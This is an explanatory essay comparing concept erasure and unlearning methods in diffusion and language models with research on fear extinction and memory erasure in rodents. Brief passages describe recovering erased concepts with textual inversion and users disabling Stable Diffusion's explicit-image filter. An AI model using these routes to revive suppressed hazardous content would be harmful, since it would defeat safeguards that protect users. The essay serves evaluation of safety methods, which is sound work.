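# Does erasing a concept from a generative model delete it or only suppress it?

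## What concept erasure does to a model, and what deletion would mean

Concept erasure edits a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. It is a branch of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining from scratch. Developers want it when a model copies a living artist, draws pornography, repeats someone's private details or helps someone make a weapon, and retraining would cost too much.

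Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download, imitates Van Gogh well. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) showed how to stop it from doing so by changing its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what a network computes. After the edit, a prompt that names Van Gogh still produces the requested subject, but not in his style.

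There are two hypotheses about what the edit did inside the model. Under the suppression hypothesis, the network still stores the style, and something learned during the edit keeps it out of the output. Under the deletion hypothesis, the stored basis of the style is gone, and the model is no closer to painting a Van Gogh than one that never learned how. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) draws nearly the same distinction, between "guidance-based avoidance" and "destruction-based removal". The images alone cannot show which hypothesis is correct. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model returns a coherent image even when the prompt is a string of random letters, so both hypotheses predict a pleasant landscape without the swirls.

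Suppression can be a very small change. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a toy network that detects which features are present in its input. Training pushes the output for one feature close to zero, but adjusting a single number, that feature's bias, restores it. Psychologists face a similar question about extinction, the decline of a learned response when its cue repeatedly appears without the expected outcome. The animal stops responding, but the memory may remain.

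### How a prompt becomes a picture, or a fact

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into an image and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this on the result for about fifty rounds. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and decompresses the result at the end.

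The model uses the prompt in every round of denoising. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers called embeddings. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network multiply each embedding by two weight matrices to produce a "key" and a "value". They also compute a "query" for each region of the half-finished picture. Where a query matches a key, the layer mixes the corresponding value into that region, which is how the words "Van Gogh" affect the brushwork.

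The rest of the network contributes to an image whether or not the prompt names what it shows. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of them generated from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car when the word was present, while self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another, contributed in both cases. An edit to the text pathway could therefore disconnect a style from its name without removing the model's ability to produce it.

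One more step matters for erasure. At each round the program usually runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. Write x for the half-finished picture, c for the prompt, ∅ for an empty prompt and ε for the predicted noise. The program then uses

ε(x,∅) + α[ε(x,c) − ε(x,∅)]

with α greater than 1. The bracket holds whatever the prompt adds to the prediction, and α turns it up. This technique is classifier-free guidance.

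A language model works on text split into small pieces called tokens. Given the tokens so far, it passes lists of numbers (activations, or hidden representations) through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the training text. If many documents name the capital of France, "Paris" becomes the likely continuation of "The capital of France is". No single weight holds that fact. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe knowledge as entangled across millions or billions of weights. They also cite an experiment in which unlearning worked equally well on randomly chosen parts of a network, which casts doubt on the idea that erasing a fact requires first finding where it is stored.

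### The methods, by what each one changes

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. The procedure keeps one frozen copy of the model and trains another, so that the trained copy's prediction under the prompt c matches this target, which the frozen copy supplies:

ε(x,∅) − η[ε(x,c) − ε(x,∅)]

The first term, ε(x,∅), is the noise the original model predicts with no prompt, roughly its prediction for a picture in general. The term ε(x,c) is its prediction when the prompt is "Van Gogh". The bracket is the difference between the two, which guidance amplifies to move the picture towards the style. The minus sign reverses this difference, so the name now moves the picture away from the style, and η sets the strength of the edit. When the new prediction is used in the guidance formula, the push away from the style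 becomes αη times the original difference, provided the edit doesn't change the prediction made without a prompt.

The target covers only what the network predicts when the prompt is c, so it doesn't penalize weights that could still produce the style under another prompt. The method has two versions, and how far the edit spreads depends on which weights each one changes. ESD-x changes only cross-attention, and it removes Van Gogh's style "specifically when his name is mentioned in the prompt". ESD-u changes the other weights, and it also removes aspects of Van Gogh from other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues prefer ESD-u for erasing nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

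*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits a model without a training run by solving an equation for new key and value matrices. These matrices map the embedding of an artist's name to the outputs that "art" used to produce, while keeping the keys and values for a list of other concepts as close as possible to the originals. The edit takes less than a minute. ESD-x and UCE are old by the field's standards, but researchers still use them as baselines, as in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

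Methods for language models usually start from a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model should keep working. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs the usual training procedure in reverse on the forget set. It adjusts the weights to make that text less probable, in the hope of undoing what training did. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the updates stay about as large after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, so the weights keep changing and the model ends up producing gibberish.

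Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

averaged over the forget set, where p is the probability the edited model gives to the forgotten answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. Once p is far below p₀, the fraction is close to zero and the push fades. As β shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

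The task-vector method does not use a forgetting objective. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues train a copy of the model to do more of the unwanted thing. They subtract the original weights from the copy's weights to get a direction, then move the original weights some distance the opposite way. Lu and colleagues apply the same method to image models, where the copy is trained to produce more Van Gogh, for example.

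Random labelling overwrites what a classifier has learned by training it on the forget set with wrong labels, such as "frog" or "ship" for photographs of airplanes. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a filter that limits the change to the weights that matter most for the forget set. The equivalent for language models is training on plausible but false names and facts.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the intermediate layers. As Ren and colleagues describe it, RMU trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random direction at one chosen layer, while text from the retain set produces the same activations as before. Later layers then receive noise where they used to receive a representation of, say, virology. Ren and colleagues trace the method to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice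 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. An early version of that work used a direction specific to the topic. It subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at" a topic from those for "You are a novice at" it, and pushed the model along the difference.

### Four things "deleted" can mean

A researcher who calls a concept deleted may mean that the model no longer generates it, that it is hard to recover, that nobody can detect a trace of it inside the network, or that the model matches one trained without the relevant data. One of these claims can be true when another is false, and much of the disagreement over erasure comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

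The weakest standard for deletion, and the easiest to check, is that the concept no longer appears in the model's output. Lu and colleagues used ESD-x to erase ten objects and three art styles. With plain prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in 3.6% of the pictures. The figure rose to 65.9% when they used textual inversion, which leaves the weights alone and searches for an input embedding that makes the model produce the concept. The model nearly met the standard on plain prompts, even though it could still produce the concept when given a better input.

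A stronger claim is that the erased concept is hard to recover. Ren and colleagues note that a powerful enough search can draw things out of a model that it never learned, so the test is whether recovery takes less effort than it would in a model that never learned the concept. *Hidden not Deleted* also requires a revived detector to distinguish inputs with the feature from inputs without it, because a larger output alone doesn't show that the detector works again.

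Even where recovery is hard, erasure may leave detectable traces in the network. Ren and colleagues tested a model on invented authors, some of whom it had to forget, some of whom it kept, and some of whom it had never seen. After unlearning by gradient-ascent methods, the activations for kept and unseen authors still lay close together, while those for the forgotten authors formed a separate, distant cluster. The gap tended to be wider when unlearning worked better. A probe, a small classifier trained on internal activations to test what information they carry, should easily pick out the forgotten authors. The experiment did not measure how hard recovery would be, so it is only suggestive here. The separate cluster suggests that the network processes these names differently, which is weaker evidence than finding the authors' biographies intact. But a model that had never been trained on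 the forgotten authors would process their names like those of the unseen ones.

A model with no detectable trace of a concept may still be nothing like one that never had the data. When Ilharco and colleagues used gradient ascent to stop GPT-2 Large, an older language model, from writing toxic comments, the toxic share of its output fell to zero. But its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion. A network in that state presumably contains little recoverable information about toxicity or anything else, whereas a model trained without the toxic comments would still be able to write English.

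That comparison model is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Most of the field treats it as the standard for complete removal. Fan and colleagues trained one for a small image generator by leaving out all the airplane images. Given the label "airplane", it generated something unrelated, while its images of cars and horses were still good. Applying gradient ascent or random labelling to a model trained on all the classes also damaged its images of the other classes. *Position* (2026) reserves the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match this reference. It argues that making an output unlikely, overwriting it or training the model to refuse has a different aim.

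A model that matches the reference can still produce the unwanted output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse, but it draws a recognisable Mickey because the data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has the same problem. It was a new model, trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on data filtered to remove explicit images. On 4,703 test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 pictures with exposed body parts, against 796 from the older version 1.4. Their own edit of version 1.4 reduced the count to 134. The edited model is better if the aim is clean output, but the counts don't show whether it resembles a model that was never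 trained on such pictures.

Using a retrained model as the reference is also difficult, because it can be unclear which training data to leave out. This forget set is reasonably clear for a person's medical record, but not for a style. Gandikota and colleagues concede that a visual concept may come from "a large and unknown subset of the training data", and someone retraining without Van Gogh would have to decide whether to exclude posters, coffee mugs and the work of imitators. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues raise the same problem with Spiderman and Halloween costumes. If too little data is excluded, the model will still learn the concept, but excluding too much will remove other concepts as well.

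Deletion also faces a mathematical obstacle. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves limits on how closely any method can match retraining when it has only the trained model and the forget set. The simplest case is a learner that sorts numbers by a cutoff. Ordinary training needs to keep only the example that fixes the cutoff. If that example is deleted, the retrained cutoff would depend on the next example, which the learner didn't keep. To be ready for any deletion request, it might need to store the entire dataset. Plain gradient ascent works under this restriction, and ESD has even less information, since it gets only the concept's name instead of a forget set.

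For the Van Gogh case, the most informative evidence combines two of the four meanings by comparing how much effort it takes to bring the style back with how much it takes to teach the style to a model that never learned it. This comparison is rare because training the second model is expensive.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues instead distinguish removal from suppression. They define removal as eliminating the influence of particular training data on a model's weights. In practice, this means retraining all or part of the model, or using a method proven to give a result close to retraining. Suppression makes unwanted content less likely to reach the user. It includes filters around a model, as well as edits to the model itself that come without a guarantee about the training data. By this definition, ESD and UCE count as suppression, regardless of how they change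 the weights.

Suppression and removal are not interchangeable. Suppression may leave the information in the weights, and removal may leave the model able to work out an equivalent, as with Mickey Mouse. Removal also applies only to discrete items in a dataset, so it can't directly target a pattern such as "Spiderman" that a model has put together from many sources. Experiments can still provide evidence about whether a network's ability to paint in Van Gogh's style has survived an edit, even if nobody can list the pictures that ability came from. It therefore seems too strong to call a request to remove the style close to a category mistake, as this view of removal implies.

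In their survey, Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. They class gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as removal-intended because these methods try to reverse the effect of training on the weights. The suppression-intended methods are random or false labels, trained refusals, RMU and filters, whose designers accept that the model may still encode the material. However, the survey finds no theory that guarantees removal by gradient ascent and no direct evidence of it, and concludes that the removal-intended methods mostly behave like suppression. In their account, gradient ascent teaches the model to treat the material it was meant to forget as a signal to answer badly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise puts most gradient-based methods on the lowest level of its scale, where the output has changed under ordinary prompts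 but the knowledge may persist.

A method's intended effect, its guarantees and its actual effect on a network can therefore differ. Only the actual effect bears on the two hypotheses about Van Gogh, and determining it requires an experiment.

### Privacy requests and open weights

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often take it to cover trained models as well as databases. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues caution that lawyers are still debating this, and that the appropriate remedy depends on the complaint. Suppressing a model's output does not resolve the complaint of someone who never agreed to the use of their data in training, but it may satisfy someone who objects to exposure. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results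 from users in member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying records. Even deletion would not protect everyone, because a model can combine what it learned from data about similar people with details in a prompt to guess the health of a person whose records it never saw.

Whether erasure deletes a concept or only suppresses it matters more when a developer publishes the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch the prompts, filter the results and forbid retraining, and Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for many commercial uses. Those controls are lost once users can download the model. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, and users quickly learned to switch it off. Gandikota and colleagues proposed ESD to solve this problem. They argued that users cannot easily circumvent an edit to the weights,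 so the edited model is "safe to distribute". That assurance is much weaker if the edit only suppresses, because the downloaded model still contains the erased concept. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) finds that most of the approximate methods it examined only suppress, and warns that people are already sharing models presumed safe whose middle layers still hold recoverable erased material.

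## Extinction in animals: evidence for inhibition and for erasure

Researchers who study fear in animals have long argued over the same two possibilities, usually calling suppression "inhibition" and deletion "erasure". They have the advantage of creating the memory themselves, so they know when the animal learned it and can measure how strongly the animal acts on it.

The standard procedure starts with fear conditioning. In the version used in *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* (Ponnusamy, Zhuravka and colleagues, 2016), rats in a chamber heard a 30-second tone and got a mild shock through the floor during the last two seconds. After four of these pairings, the tone made the rats freeze, which means they stopped all movement except breathing. The share of time spent freezing is the usual measure of fear. Three days later, in a different chamber, the rats heard the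 tone 53 times, five seconds apart, with no shock. They froze less and less, a decline called extinction, and by the end of the session they froze about as little as rats that had heard no tones that day. The next day they still showed little fear of the tone, while rats that had skipped extinction froze more than 80% of the time.

Ordinary forgetting can't explain the decline. Barad (2006), in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, notes that conditioned fear lasts for life, essentially unchanged, without further training. So the tones without shocks must have either undone the association between tone and shock or taught the rat something else that keeps it from acting on that association.

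### Four tests for a surviving memory

Experimenters use four tests to check whether the original association survives extinction. In three of them (spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement), fear returns even though the animal never experiences the tone and the shock together again. The fourth, rapid reacquisition, does involve new training, and the evidence is how little of it the animal needs to relearn the fear.

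Spontaneous recovery is the return of extinguished fear after time has passed. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017) measured how long it takes in rats, using the conditioning chamber as the cue instead of a tone. The rats learned to fear the chamber, spent 30 minutes in it the next day without a shock, and froze little when they returned a day later. Separate groups of six to nine rats went back after a further 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. Fear was still low at 7 and 14 days but had returned at 21 and 28, so an experiment that stopped at two weeks would have found no recovery. Because the rats had received no shocks in the meantime, whatever made them freeze must have survived extinction.

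Fear also returns after extinction in people. *Orexin A Differentially Influences the Extinction Retention*, a 2018 study, measured fear by skin conductance. Fear returned both in 21 people whose fear memory was recent and in 22 whose memory was older.

Renewal is the return of fear when the cue appears outside the context where extinction took place. In the common design, conditioning takes place in chamber A, extinction in chamber B, and the test back in chamber A. Some of the fear at the test could then be fear of chamber A, where the shocks happened. Testing the animal in an unfamiliar chamber C rules out that explanation, and Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, report that fear returns in both designs. Myers, Ressler and Davis (2006), in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, found large renewal, as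 well as large spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, in rats whose extinction began 72 hours after conditioning. Renewal implies that the rats kept the original association and tied what they learned during extinction to the place where they learned it. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a patient who loses a fear of public speaking in a therapist's office but feels it again at work.

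Reinstatement is the return of extinguished fear after the animal receives the shock alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, gave mice three pairings of tone and shock, followed by 36 tones without shock over three days. Twelve of the mice then received three shocks with no tone. The next day they froze more at the tone than twelve mice that had received no extra shocks. The mice received these shocks in one chamber and were tested in another, so fear of the room doesn't explain the difference. The shocks might still have made them more fearful in general. There is some evidence against this, because the tone reactivated more of the cells that had been active during the original conditioning. But more cells were active overall in these mice, so some of the extra overlap is to be expected. In people,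 *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) also found reinstatement of fear to a cue that had undergone ordinary extinction.

Rapid reacquisition is quick relearning after extinction. In another of Haubrich and colleagues' experiments, rats that had been through extinction spent four minutes a day in the feared chamber and received one weak shock at the end of each visit. In the control group, a single shock brought the fear back by the next visit. Relearning this fast suggests that the rats had kept something from their earlier training, which psychologists call savings. But that conclusion needs a comparison with rats that never learned the fear, since one weak shock would frighten them too. The experiment did not include such rats, as both groups had the same earlier training.

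### One cue with two meanings

Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, gives the best-known explanation of these results. In his account, extinction adds new learning without destroying the original. The tone becomes ambiguous. It can mean that a shock is coming or that no shock is coming, and the animal uses the context to tell which, much as a reader can usually tell what "bank" means from the rest of the sentence.

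Context here includes not only the room but also the animal's internal state and the passage of time (Milad and Quirk, 2012). Carpenter and colleagues mention experiments in which being caffeinated counted as a context. Under this definition, spontaneous recovery is a kind of renewal in which the time has changed instead of the place. In reinstatement, the shock reminds the animal of the tone's original meaning.

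After extinction, fear tends to prevail when an animal is put in an unfamiliar chamber. The animal seems to treat the cue as dangerous in general and safe only where extinction took place. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, a 2021 review, finds that neither pavlovian extinction nor the extinction of actions performed for a reward depends substantially on erasure.

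If extinction works by inhibition, then damaging the inhibition should bring the fear back. The circuit is fairly well known. Conditioning strengthens connections in the lateral amygdala, which sends signals to the central amygdala, whose output produces freezing. After extinction, part of the prefrontal cortex excites a small group of inhibitory neurons, the intercalated cells, which reduce that output. In *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, An, Kim and colleagues (2017) gave rats one extinction session and the next day injected a toxin that killed about half of these cells. The treated rats froze more at the conditioned tone than rats given a harmless version of the toxin, as inhibition predicts.

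Haubrich and colleagues reached a similar result with a drug. They returned rats to the feared chamber for three minutes and then injected cycloheximide, which blocks the protein synthesis that a recalled memory may need to be stored again. Rats that had not been through extinction became less afraid, while those that had became more afraid. The drug seems to have weakened whichever memory the visit had called up. In the rats that had been through extinction, that was the memory of safety, and the original fear memory was still present.

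### Extinction without recovery

Some kinds of extinction leave no sign of the original fear on these tests. When Myers and colleagues waited only 10 minutes between conditioning and extinction, their rats showed no reinstatement, renewal or spontaneous recovery. With a wait of up to an hour, all three effects were weak, and only spontaneous recovery was statistically significant.

This timing fits a known property of synapses, the connections between neurons. Rapid stimulation strengthens a synapse for a long time. Slow stimulation can reverse the change, a process called depotentiation, but only within minutes to an hour. Extinction that starts inside this window might undo the fear memory at the synapses that hold it. Barad adds evidence from another laboratory, where drugs that block a type of calcium channel prevented extinction that began an hour or more after conditioning but had no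 effect on extinction that began at once. This is a good reason to think that early and late extinction work differently, but it doesn't show that early extinction erases the memory.

Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the early effect. Chang and Maren (2009), in *Early extinction after fear conditioning*, found that extinction soon after conditioning suppressed freezing only briefly. Long-term extinction was poor even when the session began six hours after the shocks. Ponnusamy and colleagues list further failures of immediate extinction in rats, mice and people.

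Their experiment supported it. They divided 69 rats into five groups. One received the standard extinction procedure and another no extinction. A third went through extinction 10 minutes after conditioning. A fourth heard three tones as a reminder 10 minutes before the main extinction session, a procedure meant to rewrite the memory while recall has made it unstable. The fifth had the same two sessions in the opposite order. A second experiment tested separate rats 3.25 hours after extinction.

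| Procedure | Fear after 3.25 hours | Fear after 1 day | Fear after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction | High | High | High |
| Standard extinction | Low | Low | High |
| Immediate extinction | Low | Low | Low |
| Reminder, then extinction | High | Low | Low |
| Extinction, then reminder | Low | Low | Low |

After 21 days the fear had returned only in the standard group, although the difference between that group and the group that got the reminder first was not quite statistically significant. Ponnusamy and colleagues doubt that erasure explains most of this, because a reminder given after extinction also prevented recovery, and it could not have made the memory unstable before extinction. They suggest that two different sessions make the memory of extinction easier to retrieve.

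They also doubt that immediate extinction works by stopping the fear memory from stabilising. Drugs that block stabilisation normally leave an animal afraid for several hours, and the fear is gone by the next day. The rats given immediate extinction were already unafraid after 3.25 hours. They suggest that a rat that meets danger and safety within a few minutes may store both as one episode, in which safety dominates. However, the early loss of fear is also compatible with depotentiation, another form of erasure, which should take effect immediately because it reverses the change at the synapse.

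Differences in how frightened the rats already were may explain the conflicting results between laboratories. In the experiments where immediate extinction failed, the rats froze about 80% of the time before the first tone of the session. In Ponnusamy and colleagues' experiment, they froze 40% of the time or less, probably because the two chambers were so different. Every later test in that experiment also took place in the extinction chamber, so it could not have detected renewal.

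Studies of very young animals provide a separate argument for erasure. According to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, a 2025 review, simple extinction has erased fear memories in young mice but not in adult ones. Gogolla and colleagues proposed in 2009 that perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules around neurons, protect fear memories from erasure. If these nets are still immature in young animals, extinction could erase memories that it cannot erase later.

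This evidence came from males. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (Malik, Park and Kim, 2023) describes work on 18-day-old rats in which males and females learned to fear a cue equally well and lost the fear at the same rate. The males then showed no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery, while the females showed all three. Malik and colleagues think females may mature faster. It is also possible that young males keep the fear memory but do not tie extinction to a context, in which case a change of context would make no difference. The hippocampus is important for learning about contexts, but temporarily inactivating it during extinction did not abolish renewal in the females or produce it in the males.

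Longer extinction training can also prevent recovery. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* (Bevilaqua, Rossato and colleagues, 2008) discusses rats that had learned to avoid a place where they received a shock. After longer exposure without the shock, spontaneous recovery was hard to find. Restoring the avoidance required gene expression and protein synthesis in the hippocampus, as the original learning does. Kida (2018), in *Reconsolidation/destabilization, extinction and forgetting of fear memory as therapeutic targets for PTSD*, also cites work in which repeated extinction sessions prevented spontaneous recovery, and takes this as a sign that recovery results from too little extinction. Presenting the tones close together is not enough by itself. Ponnusamy and colleagues' standard procedure did this with 53 tones, and three weeks later those rats froze about as much as rats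 that had never been through extinction.

### Why a failure to recover proves less

The return of fear after extinction is more informative than its absence. If fear returns without any new pairing of tone and shock, some of what the animal originally learned must have survived. If fear does not return, the experimenter knows only that these tests failed to bring it out at the delays and in the places tested. Both erasure and strong inhibition would give that result.

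Haubrich and colleagues produced the second situation deliberately. After extinction, they put some rats back in the chamber for three minutes on days 7, 14 and 21. On day 28, rats that had stayed in their cages showed spontaneous recovery, but the rats that had been put back did not. The short visits did not reduce fear in rats that had never been through extinction, so the visits probably didn't erode the fear memory. They seem to have strengthened the memory of extinction.

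A drug had a similar effect on rapid reacquisition. After a brief return to the chamber, some rats received sodium butyrate, which enhances memory. They needed three weak shocks to regain their fear, while control rats needed one. An experimenter who saw only the later tests might have called either result erasure.

The animal's condition can affect the tests too. Malik and colleagues cite a study in which 11-month-old mice showed no reinstatement, except for males that had had a running wheel since they were eight months old. It seems unlikely that exercise determines whether extinction erases a memory, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

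Bevilaqua and colleagues therefore describe the evidence from prolonged extinction as showing "formal erasure". The available measures no longer detect the response, but a fragment of the memory may remain somewhere in the brain and reappear much later. More behavioural tests can't rule this out, since there will always be one that nobody has tried, but it becomes less plausible as the tests become more varied and the delays longer.

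Recovery shows that some of the memory survived extinction, but not how much. If an animal's fear returns at half its original strength, extinction may have erased part of the memory and inhibited the rest, or it may have left the whole memory intact under inhibition that has only partly worn off.

### Evidence from synapses and memory cells

An and colleagues looked for erasure in the amygdala. They took brain slices from rats at different stages of training, stimulated the fibres that carry sensory signals from the thalamus to the lateral amygdala and measured how strongly the cells there responded. In untrained rats, the response was 5.3 picoamps for each microamp of stimulation. Conditioning raised it to 8.8. After one, two and three extinction sessions, it was 6.7, 5.6 and 4.7. The differences between the three extinction groups were not statistically significant, and all three responses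 were closer to the untrained level than to the conditioned one.

Two signs of inhibition were present after one session. The tone activated cells in the prefrontal cortex, and the synapses that excite the intercalated cells had grown stronger. Both signs had disappeared after further sessions, and killing the intercalated cells no longer brought the fear back. An and colleagues conclude that extinction depends mainly on inhibition at first and mainly on erasure as training continues.

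These measurements are good evidence that extinction reverses a change made by conditioning, but weaker evidence that the memory is gone. They average over many cells, and an average can return to its original value while individual connections remain altered. An and colleagues acknowledge that fear can return even after repeated sessions. They suggest that the amygdala may lose its part of the memory while other regions, such as the prefrontal cortex, keep theirs. If so, extinction could erase the memory at one set of synapses and the animal could still recover its fear.

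Barad concludes that extinction involves "both, of course", erasure and inhibition. This conclusion predates An and colleagues' experiments and rests on the delay between conditioning and extinction. Extinction that begins days after conditioning meets every test for inhibition, whereas extinction that begins within 10 minutes looks like erasure. Barad suggests that something similar happens when tones without shocks are mixed in among the original pairings. The animal may then weaken the association to match the actual risk of shock, instead of learning a separate rule about safety. An and colleagues agree that both processes exist but tie the balance between them to the amount of training. The evidence for inhibition is stronger because it includes fear that came back, while the evidence for erasure depends on fear that did not return and on changes in one part of the brain.

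Newer methods let researchers test the cells that took part in the original learning. Li and colleagues used a virus to label amygdala cells that were active during conditioning and make them sensitive to light. After three days of extinction, the mice froze much less at the tone. But when light switched on the labelled cells, the mice froze as much as mice that had not undergone extinction. Switching on cells labelled during a different stressful experience, defeat by another mouse, did not have this effect. So the cells active during conditioning could still produce the fear response after extinction had reduced it.

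This is compatible with the synaptic evidence. Light activates the cells directly, bypassing the fibres that normally carry the tone to the amygdala, and An and colleagues found weakening in those connections. A tone could lose much of its ability to trigger a fear memory while the rest of that memory remained usable.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove what was left of the memory. They confined mice in a narrow tube for six hours after each extinction session, a form of stress that releases dopamine in the amygdala. The mice then froze much less in response to light. The light still made them freeze more than they did without it, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the memory as eradicated.

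Two groups of cells in the hippocampus roughly correspond to Bouton's two meanings. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, describes one group that is active during conditioning and another that is active during extinction. Stimulating the conditioning group brings back freezing even without a cue, and stimulating the extinction group suppresses it. However, *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, reports that in part of the prefrontal cortex the two groups increasingly overlap as the animal learns that the cue is harmless, and suggests that some fear cells join the extinction group. If so, finding the original cells alive and active would not prove that they still store the fear.

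## Reconsolidation: whether a recalled memory can be rewritten or erased

Extinction, which presents a cue many times, mostly adds a competing memory and usually leaves the original in place. Researchers studying reconsolidation ask whether one brief reminder can make the original memory changeable. A new memory is fragile for some hours, until neurons make the proteins that stabilise it, a process called consolidation. Neuroscientists used to think each memory was consolidated only once. The reconsolidation hypothesis is that recall can make a stored memory unstable again, so the brain has to store it again. If so, blocking the second storage should weaken the original memory.

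An early sign that a recalled memory might be open to change came in 1968, when Misanin, Miller and Lewis reminded animals of a feared cue and immediately passed an electric current through their brains. The treatment prevented the animals from showing fear of the cue later, as Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) recount in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Nader, Schafe and LeDoux published in 2000. They trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. Later they played the tone without the shock, then infused anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, into the part of the amygdala thought to store the fear. In later tests, the rats behaved as if they had forgotten. This happened whether the reminder came one day after conditioning or 14 days after, by which time consolidation should have been long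 over. Rats that received the drug without a reminder kept their fear, so anisomycin doesn't simply destroy stored memories. Rats that received it six hours after the reminder also kept their fear, which suggests that the memory had become stable again by then.

Ponnusamy and colleagues note that with treatments of this kind, the fear typically disappears only after the first few hours. The drug therefore doesn't work by calming the animal.

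Not every laboratory gets this result. In one series of experiments, including exact copies of published ones, rats received anisomycin, cycloheximide, rapamycin or propranolol after hearing a feared tone, and none of the drugs caused amnesia. The doses were high enough to have their usual effects on other measures, such as body weight. However, these drugs were injected into the body, whereas Nader and colleagues infused theirs directly into the amygdala.

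### When recall makes a memory unstable

According to *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* (Vaverková, Milton and Merlo, 2020), a recalled memory can be changed only if the reminder also produces a prediction error, a mismatch between what the animal expects and what happens. The error has to be large enough for the memory to need correcting, but not so large that the brain stores the experience as a new memory. A short reminder usually meets this condition, and a long one leads to extinction. Vaverková and colleagues call the range between the two "limbo", in which a drug that blocks protein synthesis affects neither the original memory nor the extinction memory.

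| Exposure to the cue without a shock | Presumed process | Fear later, if a drug blocks protein synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, with no prediction error | Recall only | Unchanged |
| Brief, with prediction error | Reconsolidation | Reduced |
| Intermediate | Limbo | Unchanged |
| Long | Extinction | Still high, because extinction fails |

How long a reminder should last depends on the memory. For an ordinary fear of a chamber, three minutes back in the chamber is enough to make the memory unstable, and 30 minutes produces extinction. Kida reports that old memories and those formed with strong or repeated shocks need about ten minutes. Longer reminders made even memories more than two weeks old unstable, which early experiments had suggested was impossible.

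A drug that blocks protein synthesis harms the memory of the shock when it acts after a short reminder, but after a long one it harms the new memory of safety and leaves the fear. These opposite effects are the main reason to think that brief recall and extinction act on different things. The distinction could apply to any system that learns, since changing stored material while it is active may not have the same result as training the system not to act on it.

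These conditions also make the hypothesis hard to test. If a drug weakens a memory after a reminder, researchers conclude that the memory had become unstable. If the drug does nothing, they can conclude that the reminder was too short, too long or not surprising enough. Vaverková and colleagues acknowledge the risk that no result would count against the hypothesis, and want a marker of instability that doesn't depend on behaviour.

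Kida describes experiments in which blocking particular molecules, including those that break down proteins at the synapse, prevents memories from becoming unstable. A memory protected in this way survives a drug that would otherwise disrupt it. That result is hard to explain if "instability" is only a name for the cases in which the drug happened to work. But the experimenters still infer instability from how much fear the animal shows later, so they don't yet have the independent marker that Vaverková and colleagues want.

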